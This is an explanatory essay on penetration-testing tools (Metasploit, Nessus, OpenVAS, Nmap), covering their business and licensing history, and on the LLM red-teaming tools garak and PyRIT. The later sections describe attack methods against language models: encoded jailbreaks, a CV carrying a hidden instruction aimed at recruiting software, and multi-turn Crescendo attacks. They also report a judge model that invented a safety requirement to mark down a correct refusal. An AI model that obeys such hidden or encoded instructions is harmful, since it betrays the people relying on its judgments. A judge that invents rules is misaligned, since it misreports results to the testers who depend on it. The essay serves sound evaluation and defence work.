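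OffSec's stated reason is that the exam should test skill in "identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities, not in automating the process". The scoring supports this, since candidates need 70 of 100 points and no machine is worth more than 20. Someone who could only run Metasploit modules would fail badly. On each of the three stand-alone machines, half the points are for getting in and half for gaining full control, which often means exploiting a second flaw.

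Candidates may still run exploits they find online, provided they give the web address. If they change the code, they must show and explain the changes. OffSec also permits Mimikatz and PowerShell Empire, two of the tools people argued about in 2019. On five of the six machines, candidates can't rely on the work Metasploit's developers do in advance. They must find a suitable exploit themselves, work out why it fails and repair it. This is a reasonable test of whether someone understands an attack, since a person who only runs modules is stuck when none of them fits.

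The line between tool and skill is not perfectly clear even here, because OffSec allows Nmap's scripts and some of them, such as the one for the vsftpd backdoor, carry out exploits. In its guide, OffSec bans certain functions wherever they appear and makes candidates responsible for knowing what their tools do.

The rule also suggests how common Metasploit has become, since there would be little point in limiting the use of a program that few candidates had. It is unknown whether the rule produces better testers. OffSec does not release pass rates or the number of people it has certified, and nobody outside the company can compare its graduates with testers who trained on Metasploit alone. The OSCP is also not a universal requirement, and Knowles and colleagues found that UK recruiters put more weight on British qualifications.

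### What testers now do alike

Testers broadly agree on the order of work. Scarfone and colleagues divide a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with the tester returning to discovery whenever an attack opens up new parts of the network. PTES has seven sections but follows much the same path from the first conversation with the client to what the tester does after a break-in. Tools and methods reinforced each other. Rapid7's *Metasploit and PTES* (2011) publicised a document in which contributor Brandon Perry matched Metasploit's modules to the steps of the standard.

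The tools also identify flaws by the same CVE numbers, but their severity ratings are less consistent. One scanner may use three levels of risk and another five. Many testing companies thought the standard CVSS scores ignored how several moderate flaws can combine into a dangerous one, so they used their own scales, which made it hard for clients to compare one year's test with the next.

In principle, a tester's demonstration should be repeatable. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording every command, and OffSec requires a report that a competent reader could follow step by step. Repeatable demonstrations are less common in commercial work. Only nine of the 32 people from testing companies told Knowles and colleagues that their reports included proofs of concept, such as a single command the client could run to check whether a repair had worked. One person called leaving them out a "business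 decision" because the company could sell the client a second test instead.

Penetration test reports have a common outline, with a part for managers and a technical part, but their quality varies enormously. Clients' descriptions ranged from "very impressed" to "so shocking, it's hilarious". Only seven of the 32 said they included any analysis of underlying causes, such as a company's failure to install patches on time. Without that analysis, a client may fix every flaw listed and get a similar list the next year.

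People still decided almost entirely for themselves which systems to test, how far to go, and what the findings meant. Several clients of a British government testing scheme believed that other organisations deliberately kept their tests narrow because the scheme penalised them for whatever the testers found. As an example of interpreting a finding, Scarfone and colleagues describe a file server that sends passwords unencrypted, which a scanner might rate as a moderate risk. A person has to recognise that the real risk may be much lower if the server is public and nobody logs in with a password.

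### Scans sold as penetration tests

PCI SSC is the council that sets security rules for the payment-card industry. Its *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see if the door is locked, and a penetration test to trying to pick the lock. The council has made this distinction since at least 2008, when its *Information Supplement* said that a vulnerability assessment "simply identifies and reports noted vulnerabilities".

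Critics object that companies often pay for a penetration test and receive only a vulnerability scan. One client told Knowles and colleagues that the reports were often "basically a Nessus output in PDF format", and testing companies complained that the practice was widespread among their competitors. The interviews can't show how often it happened, since nobody checked a sample of reports.

An inexperienced buyer could mistake a vulnerability scan for a penetration test, because Nessus already produces a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, much like a tester's findings. The card industry's rules required both scans and penetration tests. Only approved companies could do the external scans, but the rules in force in 2015 set no mandatory qualifications for penetration testers. Many buyers chose on price, and one provider said that clients were "just looking for a tick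 in the box".

The profession has mostly responded by trying to define a proper test. Chris Nickerson, a PTES founder, told Infosec Institute that loose usage had "polluted" the term. PTES proposed a minimum standard for a basic test and more demanding levels above it, so that clients could specify a level in a contract. Knowles and colleagues found that 18 of the providers and five of the clients they asked wanted consistent terms. Two more providers liked the idea but doubted that anyone could write workable definitions, and few buyers had heard of PTES.

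TrustedSec's *Apples, Pears, and Oranges* makes the case for human testers more directly. It criticises tests in which the tester does "little more than confirming what automated tools have already identified", and argues that real attackers combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. TrustedSec sells the more laborious kind of test, and Dave Kennedy founded it, so it is hardly neutral. But Scarfone and colleagues agree on the technical point, writing that scanners can't find weaknesses that appear only when an attacker combines flaws, and so may leave an assessor falsely confident.

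Exploiting flaws does not reliably distinguish penetration tests from other assessments, however. Several providers told Knowles and colleagues that they did not exploit vulnerabilities by default, even in tests they sold as penetration tests. They might instead check by hand that a finding was real and explain what an attacker could do with it. This can be more useful to a client than running a Metasploit module against every item in a Nessus report and recording which ones worked, a largely automatic process.

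Large companies are buying more automation. Pentera (2025) surveyed 500 senior security executives at firms with more than 3,000 employees in four countries, and over half said they used "software-based pentesting" to support their own testers. Pentera sells such software, and the executives were buyers rather than testers. In 2008, Scarfone and colleagues recommended regular scans and perhaps one penetration test a year, because a penetration test costs more than a scan and can break the systems it is meant to protect.

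## What happened when companies took over the tools

Nessus, Nmap and Metasploit each began as one programmer's free project, and the three programmers found different ways to fund the work. Renaud Deraison co-founded a company around Nessus, and the company later stopped publishing the code. Fyodor kept control of Nmap and sold other companies the right to build it into their products. HD Moore sold Metasploit to Rapid7, which kept it free and charged for products built on it.

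Their choices depended partly on copyright. Programmers normally own the copyright in the code they write, and a licence sets out what other people may do with it. An open-source licence lets anyone read the code, change it and pass it on. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. The BSD licence requires little more than a credit, so a company can use BSD code in a product and keep its own changes secret.

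### Tenable closes Nessus

Deraison began Nessus in 1998, released it under the GPL and co-founded Tenable in 2002. The company first restricted the plugins by making everyone except paying customers wait seven days for new ones, as his co-founder Ron Gula explained in NewsForge's *Nessus 3.0 to abandon GPL licensing*. In February 2005 Tenable tightened the terms again. *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects* (Fyodor, 2005) reports that consultants now had to fax Tenable a form asking permission before they used Nessus for a client.

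On 5 October 2005 Deraison announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge but would not come under the GPL. People could run the program but could not read its source code or pass copies on. Tenable would continue to fix bugs in Nessus 2, the GPL version, but Deraison said Nessus 3 scanned local networks about twice as fast on average.

Deraison's main complaint was that other companies were "using the source code against us" (LeMay, 2005, *Nessus security tool closes its source*). They sold or rented appliances, which are computers with the scanner already installed. Deraison also said that "virtually nobody" had improved the scanning engine in six years, and he told NewsForge that some organisations could not use Nessus because it was open source.

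Some users thought the complaint about contributions was unfair. Volunteers had written plugins instead of engine code, and one user accused Tenable of rejecting free plugins so that it could sell its own. George Theall, a Tenable employee who had written several dozen plugins as a volunteer, remembered only one or two rejections, each because another volunteer had already submitted the same check. Deraison may well have been right about the engine, but a scanner is of little use without plugins, so counting only engine programmers leaves out much of what volunteers contributed.

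Closing the code does not seem to have hurt Nessus much. In Tenable's *A new direction for open source*, Gula wrote in July 2006 that the company had added far more users, most of them on Windows, though he gave no figures. Nessus was still near the top of Fyodor's survey in 2011. Meanwhile, Tenable narrowed the free terms. *tenable alters nessus plug in licensing still not open* (2008) reported that Tenable had announced new plugin licences that distinguished home users from commercial ones. *Does Metasploit Have a Future?* (Rubens, 2009) reported that businesses needed a subscription by late 2009. Tenable still owns and develops Nessus.

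### OpenVAS, the free continuation

Tenable could not withdraw the Nessus code it had already published. Within a week, a group of British security researchers started a fork, a separate version built from a copy of the existing code (Varghese, 2005, *Nessus scanner code forked*). Tim Brown announced the fork, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Exploring the OpenVAS vulnerability scanner*. The project became OpenVAS, and its developers released version 1.0.0 in October 2007, two years after the split. Wiegand (2008), in *Network Security Scanner OpenVAS 2.0.0 Released*, wrote that the developers were still auditing the code they had inherited.

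Greenbone, the German company that now develops OpenVAS, says that several forks of Nessus appeared but only OpenVAS stayed active. Even its developers did little more than tidy up in 2006 and 2007. Greenbone's founders started the company in late 2008 to advance the project, and two other firms joined it in writing new tests. They began by deleting several thousand old tests whose licences were unclear or incompatible. In spring 2010 Greenbone started selling appliances, the kind of product Deraison had complained about.

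Greenbone then ran into the same problem. By 2017, it says, several companies were passing off its scanner and tests as their own work or advertising a cheaper alternative to its product, and only a minority contributed anything and properly followed the GPL. Greenbone moved the writing of tests in-house. It had previously given free users every test 14 days late. It now gave them daily updates without the delay, but left out tests for products used mainly by large organisations.

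The supply of free tests shrank much further in 2026. In *New VT creation dropped sharply in 2026-01*, a thread on Greenbone's forum, a user of the free edition counted 1,996 tests created in 2025 and only 11 created between February and July 2026. New tests for Microsoft's monthly updates had stopped after January. Someone replied that this was intentional, "not necessarily permanent", and meant to raise awareness of the paid products. Free users still received checks for some versions of Linux through a separate component. But the program still showed its tests as up to date, so someone scanning a Windows network could easily miss recent flaws.

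The software remains open. Greenbone publishes the central management program under a relative of the GPL, with a copyright notice that runs to 2026. The company now sells its products under the OPENVAS name, which Greenbone's *OPENVAS* describes as much better known abroad than the name Greenbone. Elmar Geese took over from co-founder Jan-Oliver Wagner in 2025, according to Greenbone's *Our History*.

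### Nmap stays with its author

When Fyodor forwarded Deraison's announcement to Nmap's users, he told them that Nmap had no plans to do the same and that he was happy with the GPL. He took no position on Tenable's decision, but he took the shortage of contributors seriously and listed ways to help, from reporting bugs to writing a new open-source vulnerability scanner.

Nmap earns its money from companies that want to include it in their own products. People who use it themselves or within their organisation pay nothing. Nmap Project's *Nmap OEM Edition* lists prices from $59,980 for a company with up to 50 employees to $119,980 for a large one, which may use Nmap in a single product line. On Linux and Mac, buyers receive the same program that anyone can download, so they are paying for permission to include it in a product. Support and updates cost extra. According to Nmap Project's *Legal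 Notices*, hundreds of software vendors have bought such licences.

Fyodor's project eventually left the standard GPL for a licence of its own, starting with Nmap 7.90 in October 2020. The new licence is based on the GPL but adds terms that forbid use inside proprietary products. The Nmap Project says in its *Nmap Public Source License* that it believes these terms meet the Open Source Definition, the usual test of whether a licence counts as open source, but it has not had the licence certified.

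Fedora, which distributes a free version of Linux, disagreed. It rejected version 0.92 of the licence because the terms singled out proprietary software companies, and the definition does not allow a licence to exclude a field of activity. The Nmap Project had let people use the first three releases under the old terms, so Fedora could still ship version 7.92, released in August 2021. It has not moved to a newer version since. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Bug 2452085* (2026) shows that Fedora's maintainer turned down an upgrade in May 2026 "due to the incompatible license".

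Fedora's users can get a newer copy from Nmap's own site, so the damage is modest. Nmap is also clearly still under development. The Nmap Project's *Nmap Changelog* lists the release of version 7.99 in March 2026 and further fixes in June, and FreshPorts' software listing *nmap devel* has a development version dated 15 October.

### The rival that changed Metasploit's licence

Metasploit 2 came under the Perl Artistic License, which allowed almost any reuse. While Moore and his colleagues were rewriting the framework for version 3, another security company released a commercial exploit tool. *Metasploit and Money* gives the company the pseudonym "Boondock Corporation". Its tool used the same programming language as Metasploit 2 and had almost the same list of exploits. Metasploit's developers decided that the exploits were based on theirs, though not copied line for line. The shellcode differed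 from Metasploit's by only a few bytes.

This was legal, and Moore writes that the developers mainly resented getting nothing back. They argued about it, hired a lawyer and wrote the more restrictive Metasploit Framework License. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 were still free to use, but their terms resembled those of commercial software. The three core developers set up Metasploit LLC to enforce the license and assigned their copyrights to it. In return, each received the right to reuse the code however he liked. The legal work and filing fees cost about $3,000.

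The licence also gave the LLC the right to distribute outside contributors' improvements in future versions, under whatever licence the LLC later adopted. This saved Moore from collecting signatures, but it gave the owner much more freedom than the contributors had.

In early 2008 the other two core developers, spoonm and Matt Miller, left to concentrate on their jobs. Moore needed replacements, so he released the whole codebase under the BSD licence, which assured newcomers that they would keep access to their own work even if he changed the terms again. When version 3.2 came out that October, the project had five core developers and a dozen part-time contributors.

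The BSD licence allowed others to do what Boondock had done. Moore accepted the risk, reasoning that a project can survive copying if it owns its trademarks and develops new code faster than its imitators. A project with full-time staff can follow this strategy more easily than one that volunteers maintain in the evenings.

### The sale to Rapid7

Rapid7 approached Moore in spring 2009 about connecting Metasploit to NeXpose, its closed-source vulnerability scanner. They built a trial version, which turned out to be the wrong approach, but the talks led to an offer for the whole project. The text of Moore's paper dates Metasploit's move to Rapid7 to October 2009, though the abstract gives 2008. His announcement, *Metasploit Rising*, went out on the project's mailing list on 21 October 2009.

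Moore explained that Metasploit needed more work than he could do in his spare time. A few people processed nearly all the patches and new modules. Almost a year had passed since the last stable release, and hundreds of new features still needed testing.

Rapid7 bought Metasploit's assets rather than Metasploit LLC itself. The paper says the LLC owned the domains, trademarks and copyrights it lists, but Moore told the mailing list at the time that he personally owned the domains, the trademarks and many of the original copyrights. Rapid7 acquired both his assets and the LLC's, so the difference hardly matters to the outcome. The purchase included full rights to the version 3 code up to 3.2, some rights to later code, training materials and a few unpublished works. The parties kept the price confidential.

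Some subscribers expected Rapid7 to close Metasploit's code, as Tenable had done with Nessus. Tom Van de Wiele hoped that users would not "have to start paying for the cool stuff" within a few years, and was uneasy about sending modules to a private company. Corey Thomas, a Rapid7 vice president, told Rubens that the company had learned from Tenable, which he said had taken from the community while "contributing nothing". This was unfair, since Tenable had given away Nessus 3 and was still maintaining the open version months after it closed the code. But Thomas also promised that Metasploit would stay open source and that Rapid7 would add its own exploits to it, and outsiders could check whether the company did so.

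Moore joined Rapid7 as chief security officer and continued to run Metasploit. The company hired three more developers soon after version 3.3 came out, and they finished three smaller releases before the end of December. Moore wrote that the project had accomplished more in three months than it otherwise would have in a year.

After Rapid7 bought Metasploit, a couple of contributors told Moore they were unhappy working on a corporation's product, even though a company had already owned the code. Many existing developers became less active from day to day, while casual users who thought the project now had a better future began sending code and bug reports. Moore reported a net gain in contributors, but he gave no numbers, and he was working for Rapid7 and writing only months after the sale.

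A year later, Rapid7 claimed in *Metasploit Anniversary Marks World's Most Successful Open Source Acquisition* that the number of users had grown more than fivefold and that developers had made more changes to the code in 12 months than in the previous three years combined. Moore explained the fivefold figure in Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit*. The number of different internet addresses contacting Metasploit's update server each month had risen from about 22,000 before the purchase to about 120,000 by September 2010.

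Counting IP addresses is a better measure than counting downloads, because it leaves out people who install a program and forget it. But a whole office can share one address, and a tester who travels can use several. Rapid7 also did not say how fast the number was growing before October 2009, when Metasploit was already popular and came with the BackTrack toolkit. Rapid7 probably helped a good deal, since it employed six developers by then, but the figure isn't enough to tell how much.

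### Free modules and paid products

Rapid7 uses a business model called open core, in which a company gives away the central part of a program under an open-source licence and sells closed products that add to it. By October 2010 Rapid7 sold two such products. Metasploit Express had a web interface that led the user through scanning a network, exploiting it and writing the report. Metasploit Pro added team features, simulated phishing campaigns and a way to route traffic from the tester's other tools through a compromised machine.

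Moore said that the free and paid versions used the same exploits and payloads. A criminal with the free framework therefore had the same collection as a paying customer, who paid mostly to save time. But Pro also had advanced techniques for evading detection. By 2026 the free framework had evasion features of its own.

Rapid7 had several reasons to give the exploits away. Thomas told Rubens that vulnerability research was "like manna" in the scanner business and that the best way to get it was from public sources such as Metasploit's contributors. Rapid7 planned to feed the results of Metasploit tests into NeXpose, which would use them to adjust its advice on what to repair. Thomas thought customers would pay for good advice, not for the vulnerability data itself. Free users could also become buyers once they needed reports or had to work as a team. Rapid7 said more than 200 organisations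 had adopted the paid editions in their first five months, but did not say how many had started with the free one.

This model gives a company that sells defences a commercial reason to publish attacks, and critics of open tools can fairly object to that. It also gives the company a reason to keep its modules reliable and well documented, which helps both testers and intruders.

Corporate ownership made companies more willing to use Metasploit. Thomas said some Rapid7 customers had refused to use it because it lacked official support and they saw it as a hackers' tool, an image reinforced by the logo on the project's website, a leering hacker in dark glasses. Rapid7 also gave paying customers partial support for the free framework, and Moore said the company's backing had "dramatically increased" acceptance among corporations. Gula had cited similar resistance when he closed Nessus's source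 code, but Rapid7 addressed it with a support contract and left Metasploit's code open.

Rapid7 still owns Metasploit and released version 6.5 in July 2026. The company is under some pressure. In August its new chief executive, Wael Mohamed, presented plans for a leaner business, according to Insider Monkey's *Rapid7 (RPD) Bets On A Sharper Focus To Reverse Its Slide*. An open-source licence does not require an owner to keep paying developers.

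### What an owner can still withhold

| Tool | Steward in 2026 | Licence | What customers pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nessus | Tenable | Closed since version 3 | Commercial use |
| OpenVAS | Greenbone | GPL and related licences | Appliances and the fuller set of tests |
| Nmap | Nmap Project | Its own, based on the GPL | Permission to embed it in closed products |
| Metasploit | Rapid7 | BSD | Products with extra features and support |

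None of these companies can take back what it has already released openly. If Rapid7 made Metasploit closed-source, anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing its exploits.

A tool's owner can release new versions under a different license, although other people's contributions may complicate this. During the Nessus dispute, Vincent Archer pointed out on a security mailing list that Tenable could relicense its own code, but would have to remove outsiders' GPL code from a closed version. Tenable could keep that code if the contributors gave permission, and Deraison said they all had. The BSD license causes less trouble because it lets Rapid7 put a volunteer's module straight into Metasploit Pro.

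Rapid7 also owns the Metasploit trademark, so although anyone may copy the code, a fork would have to build a reputation under another name, as OpenVAS did. Moore thought a project's only real advantages over someone with the same source code were its brand, its community and its developers' knowledge of the code.

New work is usually the most valuable thing an owner can withhold, and withholding it doesn't require changing the licence. Even in Greenbone's paid feed, most tests are under the GPL, and Greenbone's *License Information* says customers may redistribute single tests. But the GPL does not require Greenbone to give copies to people who have not paid. A scanner without new tests quickly becomes less useful because it can't find new flaws. An exploit framework without new work stays useful for longer because so many old machines remain unpatched.

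For the same reason, a steward who worries about misuse has to act before publication. Rapid7 could choose when to release its BlueKeep module, but it could not disable the module once the coin miners had downloaded it. It also cannot stop others from publishing an exploit it has held back, for instance on GitHub.

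## How garak and PyRIT work

NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT divide an attack on a language model into interchangeable parts, much as Metasploit separates exploits from payloads. garak comes with a large collection of ready-made tests that a user can start with one command. PyRIT mainly provides components for building custom attacks, although recent versions also include a scanner. Both can send thousands of attacks automatically, but their results are often wrong about which ones succeeded.

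### One garak run

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will follow forbidden instructions disguised in an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into characters that a simple filter won't recognise. A tester runs garak from the command line, naming the chatbot's model and garak's encoding probes. A probe is a set of prompts meant to bring out one kind of failure. If the tester names no probes, garak runs every active one.

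garak reaches the chatbot through a generator, the component that logs in, sends each prompt and collects the reply. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, the target can be anything that takes prompts and returns text. The same probes therefore work on a model running on the tester's own computer, a commercial service, or a finished application with filters around it. The tester can also turn on a buff, which changes prompts before they go out, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.

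A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so garak collects five replies to each prompt by default. It records the prompt and its replies together as an attempt. A probe with 168 prompts would produce 840 replies, more than most testers would want to read.

Detectors check the model's replies. Each one looks for a single kind of failure, and each probe specifies which detectors suit it. For the encoding probes, a detector can check whether the reply contains the decoded text. Another probe prompts the model for help with programming, and its detector checks whether the software packages the model recommends are listed in a public catalogue. If a package doesn't exist, an attacker could register its name and fill the package with malware. Many detectors search for certain words, such as a refusal phrase or an announcement that the jailbreak has worked. Others use a classifier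 trained to recognise, say, toxic language.

A component called the harness runs the sequence. By default it uses the detectors recommended for each probe, but garak's *Managing it* describes a second harness that pairs probes with detectors more freely. An evaluator then turns the detectors' results into passes and failures. garak writes a full log of the run, a shorter "hit log" of the attacks that succeeded, and a web page that summarises the scores. The main score is the attack success rate, the share of replies that a detector flagged as successful attacks.

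garak's *Reporting* points out that this rate understates the danger from a patient attacker. A jailbreak that works on one reply in five has a success rate of only 20%, but the attacker can keep trying. garak therefore also estimates hit@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. For a prompt with n replies, c of them successful, the formula is

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in five replies, two tries give 1 − 6/10, or 40%, and five tries give 100%. The last figure only means that one of the five recorded replies was a success. If every new reply had an independent 20% chance of success, five fresh tries would work about 67% of the time.

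garak also compares the target with a group of recent models from different companies. garak's *Calibration* explains the comparison, which uses a Z-score: the target's pass rate minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the models differ. If the other models resist an attack 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a target that resists it 55% of the time has a Z-score of +1.5. garak's documentation would call this much better than average, even though 45% of the attacks still work.

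The Z-scores depart from garak's earlier approach. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues wrote that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users can customise each run and applications differ in what counts as a failure. Keeping the default settings avoids only the first problem.

### One PyRIT operation

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, uses several components together for some attacks. For example, a tester might want to find out whether the recruiter's CV-scoring software in the NCSC's example of prompt injection would obey a hidden instruction.

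The tester first writes an instruction or picks one from a dataset, PyRIT's term for a collection of prompts, jailbreak templates and other raw material. A converter then changes its form, in this case by putting it into a Word document. Testers can stack converters, for example by translating the instruction into a different language before putting it into the document. Microsoft's documentation also mentions converters that rephrase a prompt in a hundred ways or lay text over an image.

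PyRIT sends the result to a target, which is often a language model. Here the first target is the folder where the recruiter's software looks for CVs, and the second is the software itself. The attack component runs the instruction through the converters, puts the document in the folder, prompts the software to assess the candidate and passes the answer on for scoring. Older descriptions of PyRIT call this component an orchestrator.

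A scorer evaluates the answer. It might return true or false (did the software recommend the candidate?), a grade from 1 to 5, or a category of harm. Some scorers follow fixed rules and others use a language model. PyRIT's memory, a database, keeps the conversations and scores for the tester to review. The other components also need it during the attack to find where PyRIT put the CV and, in a longer conversation, to look up earlier messages.

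The parts are interchangeable, so 50 prompts, 10 converters and 3 kinds of attack can be combined into up to 1,500 tests of a single target, and one more converter adds up to 150. Some combinations are useless, as with Metasploit's exploits and payloads. For example, an image converter doesn't work with a target that accepts only text.

Users don't have to write Python code to run such tests. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner for repeatable assessments and CoPyRIT, a graphical interface for people who prefer to attack by hand. PyRIT can also operate a website through a browser, as a customer would. A member of the project recommends testing this way in Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, because a tester who connects directly to the model may test the wrong version or miss a fault in the software around it.

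### Fixed prompts and attacking models

Most of garak's early probes sent the same prompts to every model. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), a comparison by researchers at Fujitsu, calls these static attacks. They take few resources to run and are repeatable, so a developer can run them before and after a change to see whether the model has improved. But a fixed list covers only a few of the ways to phrase a request, and it becomes less useful over time because public prompts can end up in the training data for new models. A model may then do well on the list without resisting other attacks any better.

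The alternative is to have a second language model write the attacks. Given a goal, it sends a prompt and uses the reply to write the next one, until a judge decides that the attack has succeeded or the conversation reaches a set limit. PyRIT includes several published strategies for this. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject. In Tree of Attacks, the attacker tries several variations and continues with the most promising ones. garak also has probes that adapt in this way.

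An attacking model can find weaknesses that nobody has catalogued, but its results are harder to interpret. Each target receives different prompts, and a low success rate may mean that the target is strong or that the attacker is weak.

The first published test of garak's attacking model used a very weak attacker, GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Derczynski and colleagues fine-tuned it on conversations in which people had led a chatbot to say something toxic. They had it talk to seven models, for five exchanges at a time, and used a classifier to count the toxic replies.

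| Target model | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

Even this attacker drew something toxic from every model, but the samples were tiny. The paper's text gives 10 conversations per model, which would make 50 replies, but the results caption gives 20, which would make 100. Only 100 replies fits the reported rate of 1.0%, since one reply in 50 is 2%. With 100 replies each, GPT-3.5 gave about one toxic reply and GPT-4 about three, too few to say which was safer. Derczynski and colleagues also warned that their training conversations were somewhat stale, because developers had already used them to teach models what not to say. All seven models are long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

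Microsoft's early results are just as dated. Its developers tried PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which the player must get a chatbot to reveal a password and the defences get stronger at each level. Using GPT-4o, PyRIT passed the first four of ten levels. Gandalf is unusually easy to score because the player can enter the password and see whether it is right.

At PyRIT's launch, Microsoft (2024) also reported that the tool had let its red team do work in hours instead of weeks. The team used automation for routine tasks and to find areas that deserved a closer look, and Microsoft did not present PyRIT as a replacement for manual probing. By May 2026, the security company Dreadnode was promising the same reduction to people who had to configure tools like garak and PyRIT. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes Dreadnode's own product, an agent that takes its goals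 in plain language.

### The likeness to Nmap and Metasploit

Like Nmap, garak classifies replies. A port scan has only a few possible outcomes, and Nmap can apply the same rules to every machine. A language model, however, can answer a prompt with any text, including a refusal that repeats half of the forbidden material or a promise to help followed by nothing useful.

garak has less in common with Nessus, which often infers a flaw from a program's version number. A garak probe has to try the attack, as Nmap's script for the vsftpd backdoor does. One attempt settled the question for that backdoor, whereas a language model may give way only on the fourth or fifth try.

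garak and PyRIT most resemble Metasploit in how people contribute attacks. Researchers often release a jailbreak as code that runs only in their own experiment, and testers have to rewrite much of it to use it on another model. Moore had the same problem with public exploits in 2003. A contributor to garak only has to write the probe, which will work with garak's existing generators, detectors and reports. PyRIT's contributors can add a single converter or scorer in the same way.

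Buffs and converters also resemble Metasploit's encoders, but they supply no decoder. A converted prompt works only if the target model can interpret the new form, so a capable model can be easier to attack this way than a simple one. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives an example in which many more encoded attacks succeeded against a version of ChatGPT than against an older, less capable model.

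Neither garak nor PyRIT has anything quite like a Metasploit payload. When Metasploit opens a session, the tester has good evidence that the attack succeeded. A jailbreak usually produces only a reply, and someone still has to read it and decide whether it contains what an attacker would want.

### How detectors go wrong

A detector that searches for words doesn't account for their context. Brokman and colleagues cite a reply stating that the model was willing to produce unethical content. The detector counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it recorded the attack as a failure. In another case, garak missed a successful jailbreak because the model left out a colon after the name of the character it was playing.

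Language models used as judges make more sophisticated mistakes. In one test, the target gave two answers to the same question, a refusal and then the forbidden advice. The judge noticed the advice but reasoned that any refusal meant the attack had failed. In another test, the target correctly refused to help someone break into a school's computers, but the judge marked it down because the refusal did not mention a way for users to report problems, a safety requirement the judge had invented.

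Such mistakes can affect the attack itself as well as the count of successes. When an attacking model adapts to replies, the judge's verdict also determines whether the conversation continues. A false success ends the attack before it has found anything, and a missed success keeps it running after it has already worked.

PyRIT's developers try to reduce these errors by combining scorers. A test for violent content might require both that the model did not refuse and that a judge found violence in the reply. The developers also suggest having people score new or ambiguous cases, because an automatic judge that is right 80% of the time can give a tester false confidence. Human scoring improves the results but gives up some of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

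### What the 37% is a share of

Brokman and colleagues measured these errors in the second half of 2024. They ran garak, PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and a scanner from the company Giskard against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts. They labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to check the scanners' verdicts. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that each scanner counted as successful.

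| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Command R was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak in garak's results but the second hardest in PyRIT's. Each scanner used its own prompts and its own method of scoring the responses, and either could explain the difference. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that people often draw conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is better, from success rates that can't support them. All six researchers work at Microsoft, which maintains PyRIT.

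Brokman and colleagues used the replies they had labelled to estimate a margin of error for each success rate. garak's largest margin was 26 points, for attacks that try to draw out a model's biases or get it to continue harmful text. That was larger than the 23% success rate garak had reported for these attacks on Command R. For garak's gradient-based attacks, which use strings of characters found by a mathematical search, the margin was at most 0.2 points. PyRIT was the most reliable scanner overall, but in a test of 20 long conversations with Llama 3, its success rate was 9% with a margin of almost 23 points.

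The study's best-known number, 37%, is garak's worst-case error rate, not an average for the four scanners or a share of all replies. Brokman and colleagues describe it as an error rate "in detecting successful attacks", which most likely means that garak's detectors missed 37% of the attacks that had worked. In their introduction, they use the looser phrase "misclassification of an attack", which could include false alarms. They left ambiguous replies out of the labelled set, so the detectors may do worse on ordinary output.

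The effect of such an error on a report depends on how often the detector misses a success and how often it raises a false alarm:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a detector misses 37% of successes and raises no false alarms. If 79 of 1,000 attacks succeed, it will catch 50 and miss 29, so the reported success rate will be 5% when the true rate is 7.9%. A tester who knows the miss rate can correct for this by dividing 5% by 0.63.

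False alarms can instead make the reported success rate too high. If the same detector also flagged 3% of the harmless replies, a reported 5% would mean a true rate of only 3.3%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the 50 reported successes would be about 21 real ones and 29 false alarms. When attacks rarely work, even a low false-alarm rate can outweigh a high miss rate. A tester needs to know both rates to tell whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

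### What has changed since 2024

garak's developers now measure both kinds of error for some detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* combines precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes, with recall, the share of real successes that the detector flags. The result is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

garak's documentation rates a detector as "excellent" above 0.8 and "good" from 0.6 to 0.8. The imaginary detector that misses 37% of successes and raises no false alarms has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.63, which gives an F1 score of 0.77. It would count as good while missing more than a third of the attacks that worked. The correct answers used in these evaluations are also not entirely independent, since some of them come from language models.

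garak's reports now include confidence intervals, such as 40.5% to 50.3% around a success rate of 45.2%. To calculate one, garak draws repeated random samples from its own results and sees how much the rate varies. If garak has error rates for the detector, it allows for those too. If it doesn't, it assumes that the detector is perfect. A scan with thousands of replies may then show a narrow interval around a figure that is badly wrong.

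In *When Scanners Lie* (March 2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu tested how garak's results change with a different judge. They collected about 23,000 replies to garak's prompts from GPT-5-mini and two other models, then compared the verdicts of garak's detectors on those replies with the verdicts of Grok 4.1, a language model. The detectors and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

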